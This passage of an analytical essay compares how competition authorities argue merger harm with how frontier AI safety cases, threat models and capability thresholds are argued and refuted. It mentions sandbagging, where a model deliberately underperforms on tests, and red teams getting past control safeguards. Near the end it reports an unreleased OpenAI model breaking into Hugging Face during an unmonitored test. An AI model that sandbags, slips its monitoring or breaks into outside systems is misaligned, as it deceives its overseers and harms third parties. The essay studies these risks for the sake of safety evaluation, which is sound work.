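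In the third case, Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, sought to buy Sidel, a leading producer of machines that make plastic bottles. The Commission feared that Tetra would use its position in cartons to take over the market for those machines. The court was not convinced that Tetra would behave this way. The Commission had ignored that some of the predicted conduct would be illegal, which might deter Tetra, and Tetra had offered commitments that left little room for such conduct. The court also found no convincing evidence that the conduct would make Sidel dominant. A related theory, that Tetra would face less competition from plastic bottles, depended on a large increase in the use of plastic for sensitive products, which the Commission had predicted without adequate support.

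The Court of Justice upheld the Tetra Laval judgment in 2005. It relaxed one requirement, holding that the Commission does not have to work out for every merger how far the threat of punishment would deter illegal conduct. But it confirmed that judges should check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it.

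All three theories failed because the Commission had not proved them, so the mergers may still have been harmful. The judgments led to calls for more economics in merger control, to the 2004 reform, and to the appointment of a chief economist. According to Duso and colleagues, the Commission did not challenge another merger on a theory of coordination until 2008.

### CK Telecoms and Intel

The next big test came after the Commission prohibited a merger between Three and O2 that would have reduced the number of British mobile networks from four to three. The Commission's main theory was that customers would lose an important competitor and face higher prices. Three's owner, CK Telecoms, appealed, and in 2020 the General Court annulled the decision. The court held that the Commission had to show harm with a "strong probability", and had not shown that Three was an unusually important competitor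 or that Three and O2 competed particularly closely. It also criticised the Commission's price calculations for leaving out the efficiencies that the court thought any merger would bring.

The Court of Justice set this judgment aside in 2023 because the General Court had used the wrong tests to reject the theory. The Commission had to show only that harm was more likely than not, and it did not have to assume efficiencies that the firms had not proved. The General Court was also wrong to require that the two networks be particularly close competitors. The Court of Justice sent the case back without finding that prices would have risen.

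Németh-Trocado argues that the General Court went too far by partly replacing the Commission's economic assessment with its own. She thinks courts should demand better evidence but not impose their own economic convictions. That line is difficult to draw, because a judge who asks whether two firms are close competitors needs some idea of what "close" means.

The Intel case was about abuse of dominance, so the Commission could study conduct that had already happened. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all of certain chips from Intel. Its theory was that these rebates shut out Intel's competitor AMD. To support this theory, the Commission tested whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates without selling at a loss.

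To see how the test works, suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips. The dominant firm charges £100 each but takes 10% off the whole order if the computer maker buys all 100 from it, which brings the total to £9,000. If the computer maker could realistically move only 20 chips to a rival, it would lose the rebate and pay £8,000 for the other 80. To match the £9,000 total, the rival could charge at most £1,000 for its 20 chips, or £50 each. If a chip costs £60 to make, even an equally efficient rival would lose money. But if the computer maker could move 40 chips, the rival could charge up to £75 each and make a profit. The rival breaks even at 25 chips, so a modest error in estimating how much of the order is open to competition can reverse the result.

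In Dell's case, the General Court found that the Commission had not properly established this share. It found errors in the calculations for the other companies too, and in 2022 it annulled the fine and the findings on rebates. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in October 2024. The Commission's argument failed at the step claiming that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The General Court left in place a separate finding that Intel had paid computer makers to delay or limit products containing AMD's chips, and the Commission imposed a smaller fine for that in 2023.

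The theory about rebates was refutable because the Commission had committed itself to a calculation that Intel could check. A final answer still took 15 years. Merging companies usually cannot wait that long, so a successful appeal may do more to change the authority's next case than to save their deal.

### How much latitude authorities keep

An authority has considerable room to protect a theory of harm from refutation, and the CMA is open about this. It can revise its theories and leave the size of the harm unspecified. It has no fixed threshold for when a loss of competition is "substantial", a word that does not necessarily mean large, and its earlier decisions do not bind it.

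In the first phase, the CMA may also rely on several theories that are unlikely to come true together. For example, it might think that a merged firm would either drive its last serious rival out of business or reach an understanding with it to keep prices high. The firm's lawyers may think this lets the CMA object to the merger whatever happens.

This reasoning is logical, however. If there is a 20% chance of the first outcome and a 15% chance of the second, and they cannot both happen, the chance of harm is 35%. A doctor can reasonably order more tests because a patient may have one of two illnesses, even if nobody ever has both. The first phase likewise determines whether to investigate further, and the firm can still try to refute each theory separately.

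The second phase is less straightforward because the CMA may base its conclusion on several theories of harm that affect the same market. This seems to allow a case in which one theory is 30% likely and an incompatible one is 25% likely, so that harm is more likely than not although neither theory is. If the firm then refuted the first theory completely, the chance of the second would rise only to about 36%, and the case would fail. The combined case is still falsifiable, but the CMA would have to be clear about how much it was relying on each theory.

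Some critics object more generally to theories about the distant future. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues that the European draft's forward-looking, qualitative theories, such as a loss of competition in innovation, make it harder for firms to predict which mergers the Commission will allow. A claim that a merger will weaken innovation over ten years is harder to check than a claim about its effect on prices next year.

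Defenders of this latitude reply that authorities reviewing a merger have to judge its future effects before the evidence exists. When a young market has no useful sales history, the CMA gives more weight to internal documents, expansion plans and the number of competitors that would remain. If it needed an exact forecast, it could hardly ever act in such a market. The Court of Justice gave a similar reason in CK Telecoms for allowing the Commission some discretion over economic questions.

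This is a good reason not to require exact numbers. An authority can be right that a merger would remove the main check on prices even if it is wrong about the size of the price rise. The same point is a weaker reason to leave "substantial" so loosely defined, because a firm that accepts every fact in the CMA's case may still not know how small the effect would have to be for the merger to go ahead. An authority's freedom to revise its theory is less troubling when the firm has a right to answer the new version. In the Schneider case, the court rejected part of the Commission's decision because the Commission had not respected that right.

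### What happened after cleared mergers

Authorities block very few mergers. According to World Commerce Review's *Updating the EU Merger Guidelines*, the Commission reviewed 2,833 mergers between 2015 and 2024, prohibited nine (about 0.3%), and required changes in around 5%. Most of the evidence about how well merger control works therefore comes from deals that went ahead.

The word counts by Duso and colleagues cannot show whether the theories in the Commission's decisions were right. They exclude 3,944 of the 6,897 cases collected, because the Commission handled those under a simplified procedure that produces decisions with very little analysis. They also omit some mergers that firms abandoned during the investigation, perhaps because the firms expected the Commission to block them.

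In 2019 the consultancy Lear reviewed past decisions on digital mergers for the CMA, including the UK's clearance of Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze. Lear found gaps in the analysis and concluded that the decisions might have missed opportunities for new challengers to emerge. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it in 2012, so an authority that looked mainly at current sales would have seen little competition to lose.

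Lear could not observe whether Instagram, on its own, would have become a serious competitor to Facebook or struggled without Facebook's money and engineers. The CMA still took the review as a warning about intervening too little in digital markets, and largely adopted the findings in its guidelines. The CMA also cites a government-commissioned report which found that the five largest digital firms had made over 400 acquisitions in ten years and that no authority had blocked any of them.

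In the largest recent study, the economists Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs measured average effects across almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission had authorised since 1990. Barbini and Renié (2026) summarise the results in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*. Both work for BEUC, a European consumer organisation that supports stricter merger control. They report that the number of patents, weighted by how often other patents cite them, fell by around 18% over the five years after a merger. Average markups (what firms charge on top of their costs) and profits rose by about 3% to 5%. These changes affected both the merging firms and their competitors.

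If mergers mostly made firms more efficient, their competitors would tend to come under pressure and have to cut their margins. Higher margins for both the merged firms and their competitors fit better with weaker competition. An earlier paper, *Mergers and Market Power* (Stiebale and Szücs, 2019), used the Commission's market definitions to identify competitors, which is more precise than treating a whole industry as one market.

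The fall in patents has other possible explanations. For example, firms may be more likely to merge when their industry is running out of ideas, in which case patents would have fallen anyway. Averages also cannot show which mergers the Commission should have blocked, or on what theory of harm. The study does count against the common complaint that European merger control has been too strict, as it also concludes.

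### Why blocked mergers leave their theories untested

Studies of cleared mergers can show that an authority missed harm, but they cannot show that it predicted harm wrongly. When an authority is most confident in a theory, it blocks the merger, as happened with Sainsbury's and Asda, and the theory goes untested. If it accepts a remedy, such as the sale of some shops, the merged firm differs from the one in the theory. Most mergers that go ahead unchanged are those where the authority found no convincing theory of harm.

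Any simple score of an authority's predictions would be biased, because the authority blocks mergers it expects to be harmful and so never tests those predictions. Suppose an authority blocked ten mergers because it predicted higher prices, and cleared 90 others, after which prices stayed flat. Its record would look perfect, but the ten predictions could all be wrong. To find out, it would have to let some of the mergers it considered harmful go ahead, and customers would pay higher prices if it was right.

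Court cases occasionally make it possible to partly test a prediction about a blocked merger. After the 2002 judgment, the Commission allowed Tetra Laval to keep Sidel, subject to conditions, so the merger it had tried to prevent went ahead. However, the conditions may have prevented some of the conduct that the Commission had predicted. Researchers can also look for a similar merger in another country or at another time, though the firms and the market will never match exactly.

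The British mobile market shows how imperfect such a comparison can be. O2 merged with Virgin Media in 2021, and Three merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025, reducing the number of networks from four to three. The CMA had first obtained commitments on network investment and some prices. Current prices may provide some evidence about the Commission's 2016 prediction, but the 2025 merger has different owners, came nine years later and is subject to commitments that Three and O2 never made.

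## How do frontier AI safety cases argue, and where can they be refuted?

In a safety case, the developer makes the argument and reviewers look for a weak step in it, as companies do when a competition authority puts forward a theory of harm. Most safety cases for AI argue from test results to the conclusion that a system is safe enough. They are most open to refutation where the developer has to explain why a system that does badly on a test would be harmless in the real world.

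### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the safety requirement the system must meet. The arguments are claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets it. The evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds.

The objective of a safety case has to be about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process and could be true of a dangerous model.

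The scope of a safety case matters a lot to whether it can be refuted. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The developer expects people to find better ways of prompting the model and connecting it to other software, so it allows for a year of such improvements. If the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. Without a limit like this, a developer could keep citing a case long after people had learned to do much more with the model.

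Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in one of two common notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses six: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. A goal is roughly a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that breaks it into smaller goals, and a solution is a piece of evidence. GSN is well established in some industries. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it.

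*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) for its simplicity. Most of its arguments use either decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. For example, a mechanic might argue that a car is safe to drive because its brakes, steering and tyres are sound. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. The mechanic might argue that the brakes will work on the road because they worked on a test track.

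Each move depends on an extra claim, shown at the side of the diagram. The mechanic's list of parts has to be complete, and the test track has to be similar enough to the road. A critic can accept every test result and still defeat the case by showing that one of these side claims is false.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to developers into four kinds. They expected developers to move from one to the next, in the following order, as AI systems became more powerful:

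- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause a catastrophe if left alone, but monitoring and other safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and they are at least as credible as human experts.

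The later arguments in this list are probably harder to refute. One convincing demonstration of a dangerous skill defeats an inability argument. A control argument fails if a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, gets past the safeguards. A critic of a trustworthiness argument may have to find a rare situation in which the system misbehaves, possibly one the developer never tested. A deference argument is even harder to refute, because people would turn to AI advisers when the question had become too difficult for them to judge.

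Developers in 2026 seem to rely mainly on inability and control arguments. For example, Google can argue inability for a model below a critical capability level, but above that level it has to argue control, meaning that its safeguards are good enough.

### Taking one safety case apart

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument about hacking. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims might turn out to be false.

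The top claim is that releasing the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The template leaves others to decide what is unacceptable, after weighing the system's benefits. It sets no numerical limit, on the grounds that nobody could yet reliably connect test results to one. That is a fair reason, but without a limit the top claim is hard to refute. If a criminal used the system to steal £5 million, the developer could reply that this much risk was acceptable.

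The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every attack because any that is not conventional counts as novel. A developer cannot write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template calls for evidence that the developer will watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. This part of the safety case would fail if a new kind of attack did its damage before anyone noticed. It would also fail if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, and so could not recall it, or if the developer refused to withdraw a profitable product.

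For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, an amateur wants to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system cannot make the amateur as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill level up.

Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. A critic could refute this by finding an easier route to harm that the developer had missed. Some routes may be missing because governments keep them secret. The reasoning would also fail for a system that was bad at some easy tasks but good at a few difficult ones, which is possible because AI systems often have uneven skills.

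Next, the developer replaces real attacks with proxy tasks, which are exercises meant to predict success at them. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Suppose amateurs with only a search engine solve 10 out of 100 challenges, and apprentices solve 40. The claim fails if amateurs who also use the AI system solve 40. It still holds if they solve 25, because the template defines "uplift" as reaching the next level.

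The challenges might be poor predictors. If amateurs who failed them could still use the system to break into a realistic copy of a power company's network, the claim would fail even though the scores were correct. The developer might also have chosen tasks that its system is bad at, or the scores might not reflect what the system can do when it combines several skills. The level of 40 could be wrong too, since volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals.

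Finally, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the system's full capabilities. An outsider could refute the developer's result by getting a much higher score with better prompts, extra tools or further training. A hostile government might do this with a private collection of software flaws that the developer has never seen. The template allows for this by setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin. The system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 the template described the models of the time as very unlikely to be capable of this, but the question has become more pressing as models have got better at recognising tests.

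Claims near the bottom of the template are therefore much easier to refute than those at the top. A single score of 40 or higher would disprove the claim that the system scored below 40, but there is no agreed observation that would disprove the claim that the risk is acceptable.

The conclusion can also be wrong even if every test result is right. A system might not make a criminal any more skilled but still let him attack 10,000 companies in the time it used to take to attack ten. The template measures skill and leaves the number and scale of attacks to later research.

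The template's premise no longer holds for the leading models of 2026. These models can find serious flaws in widely used software, so their developers cannot plausibly argue that they would be of little use to an amateur hacker, and must argue instead that safeguards prevent malicious users from exploiting these skills. This does not refute a case about a weaker model from 2024, because each safety case covers one system. But a developer that relies on a model's inability needs another argument ready for its next model.

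### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. They object that AI developers mostly make their safety cases after development, by testing a finished model and arguing that they found nothing alarming. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, not just because test flights don't end in crashes. An AI safety case could similarly cover what the developer left out of the training data, how it trained the model, and what it will do after release.

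In 2020, Ibrahim Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismissed a similar criticism of safety cases in general, saying it was a false premise that engineers only ever produce them at the end of development. In the 2026 critique, Habli and his co-authors argue that AI developers largely do work that way.

Whether a claim is really tested depends partly on when the developer sets the threshold for passing. If the developer decides that scores below 40 pass and then runs the challenges, the system can fail. If the developer sees a score of 38 first, it can find reasons to set the threshold at 40. For a similar reason, the CMA gives more weight to company documents that predate the merger plans.

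They also object that some claims rest on evidence with no argument in between. Their example is the claim in the cyber template's diagram that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence below it is about monitoring and emergency plans, which cannot establish the claim, just as a smoke alarm cannot establish that a house will never catch fire. Having to write out the missing argument would probably have revealed the problem and led to a weaker claim, such as that the developer would catch novel attacks in time.

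The York group also finds the hazards unclear. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal, accidentally trained into a system, becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm, and who decides. A developer can reasonably limit a safety case to catastrophes, but then needs to define them.

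Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports. The York group replies that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

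This reply only partly answers him. A team whose job is to show that the product is safe can collect evidence for years and still interpret it too favourably. Starting earlier makes it harder to adjust the standard for passing afterwards, but the team is still supposed to reach the same conclusion.

### The Nimrod and the risk case

Similar worries became prominent in Britain after a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

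Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led the inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes his findings. The aircraft's manufacturers had written the safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. When it was signed off, 40% of the risks still lacked a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

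Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases in general. Many were too long, obscure or expensive. He also called them self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe without asking what might make it unsafe. He warned that a GSN diagram can have the same fault, since it starts with the conclusion. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

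The engineer Nancy Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. One of them is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a related problem, in which safety work reassures people even when it gives them no good reason to be reassured.

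*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 post to a mailing list on system safety, disputes the charge of confirmation bias and argues that critics are misusing the term. It defines confirmation bias as acting as if something is true, finding that the world seems to bear it out, and so becoming more convinced. If engineers act as if a system is safe and it then proves to be safe, the post argues, they have achieved what they wanted.

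Safety cases for frontier AI are mostly about rare disasters, and experience is a poor guide to those. The design of the Nimrod aircraft allowed fuel to reach hot pipes for decades, and leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody. For most of that time, experience seemed to confirm that the aircraft was safe. Habli and colleagues, who generally defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism of them.

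Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to make clear that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety. He also wanted the military to write them itself, more briefly and with help from the people who used the equipment. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary, defines a risk case as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so whoever wrote one would still be arguing that the aircraft was safe enough to fly.

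Clymer and colleagues propose a more adversarial version of this, in which an independent red team writes a risk case against releasing an AI system and a regulator reads it alongside the developer's safety case. The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, somewhat like the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts discuss a product and vote. Regulators could pay for the red teams, so that the case against release received at least as much expert effort as the case for it.

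Risk cases are the nearest thing in safety engineering to a theory of harm. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that industry authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. The paper does not give the authorities' reasons.

Official documents suggest that the ministry was less decisive than that. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The defence secretary had promised that year that a new regulator, which became the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), would set requirements for "platform risk cases". By 2012 the regulator had issued requirements for "air system safety cases". The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave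 Recommendations*, which later compared the government's promises with what had happened, marked the recommendation as completed and did not comment on the change of name.

Haddon-Cave had also wanted the regulator to own the risk case. The government agreed in principle, but in the end the regulator audited safety cases that other parts of the military wrote and managed. Giving the regulator ownership was arguably a bigger change than the new name. A regulator that had to write its own account of an aircraft's risks would have been in somewhat the same position as a competition authority.

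The ministry does not seem to have published a reason for dropping the term. The closest thing to one is in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which explains that safety cases put the responsibility on the operator because the operator understands the system. That is a sensible argument against having a regulator write the main document, but it gives little reason to object to somebody else writing an opposing case.

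The British experience is therefore weak evidence against the proposal by Clymer and colleagues. Haddon-Cave did not propose a separate case for the prosecution, so the ministry had none to reject when it replied to him. The experience does suggest that renaming safety cases "risk cases" would achieve little. The Military Aviation Authority admits in its manual that safety cases were all too often just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim, and a new name would not have fixed that.

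Other fields have responded to similar concerns in different ways. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, kept the term "safety case" but described the Nimrod failings in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors. In healthcare, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* suggests using safety cases to explain risks rather than to prove to a regulator that they are acceptable. A hospital that only has to describe how patients might get the wrong drug has less reason to understate the danger.

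### Defeaters

Safety engineers can also use a remedy that doesn't require a second document, which is to list the defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence) and try to eliminate them. For example, if the doubt is that a developer chose tasks its system is bad at, the developer could ask outside experts to check the selection. If a doubt turns out to be justified, the developer has to change the system or the safety case. Some doubts will remain, and the developer has to explain why it can accept them.

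In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, to the cyber template. They recommend bringing in challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Developers could decide which doubts to tackle first by considering how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

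This would reduce the confirmation bias, since a challenger succeeds by finding a fault. But the challengers would still be examining an argument the developer had framed. If the developer's list of risk models leaves out large-scale fraud, a reviewer might spend weeks on the hacking tests and never think about fraud. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether a safety analysis is complete may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

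A defeater is also a smaller claim than a theory of harm. "The testers used poor prompts" is a good reason to doubt a low score, but it does not explain how anyone would get hurt. Defeaters are therefore easier to raise, which is useful if the developer has the burden of proof, but it is harder for a decision-maker to tell a serious doubt from a trivial one.

### How confident should anyone be?

After the developer has dealt with the defeaters, somebody still has to decide how far to trust the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues compare this to judging a weather forecaster, whose predictions of sunshine may be right 95% of the time.

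Developers can therefore make a strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept low confidence in it, or make a weaker claim that they can support better, such as that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is below a stated limit. The weaker claim is usually more useful to critics too, because it specifies what the developer is ruling out.

To see how confidence adds up, Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent, the calculation is

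0.993 × 0.993 × … (seven times) ≈ 0.95.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component. Seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%, which again leaves about 95% confidence in the conclusion. If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A complete safety case has many more than seven components.

The same arithmetic weakens a competition authority's case when its theory of harm has many uncertain steps. However, 70% confidence in a safety case does not mean a 30% chance of disaster, because the system may do no harm even if the argument is wrong, for example if nobody tries to misuse it.

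Developers can raise confidence in a claim by supporting it with more than one argument. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. But if both rely on the same set of hacking challenges, one flaw in the challenges could defeat both.

It is also unclear where the percentages should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, considers one another's reasoning and revises. They used language models in place of the experts so that outsiders could repeat the process and read the reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to check but not necessarily more accurate, because the models may share the same mistakes. They found that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case.

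Published percentages would also give critics specific figures to dispute. Suppose a developer assigned 99.3% to each of the seven components, and a reviewer showed that only 60% confidence in the claim about proxy tasks was justified. Confidence in the conclusion would fall from 95% to about 58%, even if the reviewer accepted the other six figures.

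## What do threat models and risk models already provide?

The percentages in a safety case express confidence in an argument, not the chance that somebody gets hurt. To estimate that chance, a developer needs a risk model, which is a threat model with estimates of probability and damage for its steps. AI developers have published many threat models but far fewer risk models. Threat models often lack a baseline or a falsifiable prediction.

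### From computer security to AI

In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, two engineers at Microsoft, wrote STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack for threat modelling in computer security. The S stands for spoofing, or pretending to be somebody else. A programmer building an online shop might ask, for instance, whether one customer could log in as another. In the same year the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, and branch into the ways of achieving it. The attacker could pick the lock, learn the combination or cut through the door. Engineers can estimate how much each branch would cost the attacker and defend against the cheapest one first.

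The method needs some changes for AI, because the model is often the attacker's tool rather than the target. The target might be a hospital's network or a city's water supply, which the developer knows little about and cannot protect. Developers therefore tend to start from the harm and work back to the abilities a model would need, as Google does when it sets its critical capability levels.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets five conditions for deciding which abilities to track most closely. There must be a plausible route to harm, a way to measure the ability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning people could not already cause it in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

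OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these conditions, and moved nuclear weapons to a list of risks that need more research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. The first condition is easy to meet, though, because OpenAI only has to be able to identify a causal pathway. A competition authority that had identified a way for a merger to raise prices would only be starting its investigation.

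The threat model also shapes the tests. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks questions about five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. It decides in advance which automated test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but its advisers can weigh other evidence before they decide whether the model has.

### Three versions of one threat

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all worry that a model could help people with little expertise make a biological or chemical weapon, but they describe the danger differently.

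- **Anthropic:** *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's assessments, gives the threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **OpenAI:** the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats".
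- **Google:** the model gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". As in Google's other misuse thresholds, the comparison is with a world without generative AI.

These differences could change which thresholds a model reaches. Suppose a model could help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium but not spread it. The model would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Anthropic's, which includes deployment. Whether it reached Google's would depend on what happens in the reference scenarios.

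These statements are definitions, so no observation could contradict them. A developer makes a claim that could be false only when it says that a particular model has or has not reached the threshold. OpenAI's wording comes closest to describing an experiment that would settle whether a model has reached it. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another the tools available in 2021, and set both groups harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills. If the two groups did equally badly, that would be good evidence that the model was below the threshold. Google's wording is harder to test, because nobody can observe expected harm directly.

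Each threshold rests on a further claim that a model which reaches it makes an attack more likely. OpenAI expects such a model to lead to significantly more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. If years passed without an attack, the developer could credit its safeguards rather than conclude that the claim was wrong. Anthropic thinks its Claude Mythos Preview model has probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, but having added filters and other protections, it puts the catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible". Competition authorities have much the same difficulty when they block a merger, because they can't then observe whether it would have caused harm.

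Safeguards occasionally fail, which provides some evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap would be a poor natural experiment, because few contractors are likely to be terrorists, but it did refute an assumption about how widely the filters were running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second risk report, Anthropic then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

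### Thresholds that refer to the future

The companies are more specific about AI that speeds up AI research. Google's first threshold is reached when AI progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates. OpenAI's most serious threshold is reached with either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a large, sustained acceleration. To meet the second condition, OpenAI would have to make a generational improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months, which someone with access to the company's records could check.

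Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to its policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026), readers could take the February version to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less, for instance if they spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish. Under the February wording, people who agreed on all the facts could still have disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

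A clear threshold can still be hard to apply. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test cannot show that the latest one is more dangerous.

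In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold anyway. According to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the decision was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

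Acting on a forecast is sensible if waiting for proof would be dangerous, and competition authorities do it routinely. To be falsifiable, the forecast needs a date by which the doubling should be visible in the pace of progress. Without that date, a slow year could always be explained by saying that the acceleration had not arrived yet.

Developers also revise thresholds to fit their threat models better, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold concerned models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording may well describe the danger better. But a model that met the old threshold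 could fall short of the new one, so Anthropic would need to assess its models under both to show outsiders what difference the change made.

### A route without a likelihood

OpenAI's experience shows the limits of listing threats. Its 2025 framework noted that a model might get around sandboxing, which isolates it from other systems, or around the software that monitors it. Either could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

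The threat model contained roughly the right route, but the mistake was in judging how likely this model was to take it. A written estimate of that likelihood might also have been wrong, but colleagues could have challenged it. If somebody had put the chance of an escape at 2%, somebody else could have asked whether that was low enough to leave the model unmonitored.

OpenAI now requires monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train its most capable models. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. By then it suspected that another model, Astra, had reached its most serious threshold for hacking. After further tests, it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person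 guiding each step. The threshold was therefore specific enough for new evidence to change OpenAI's assessment.

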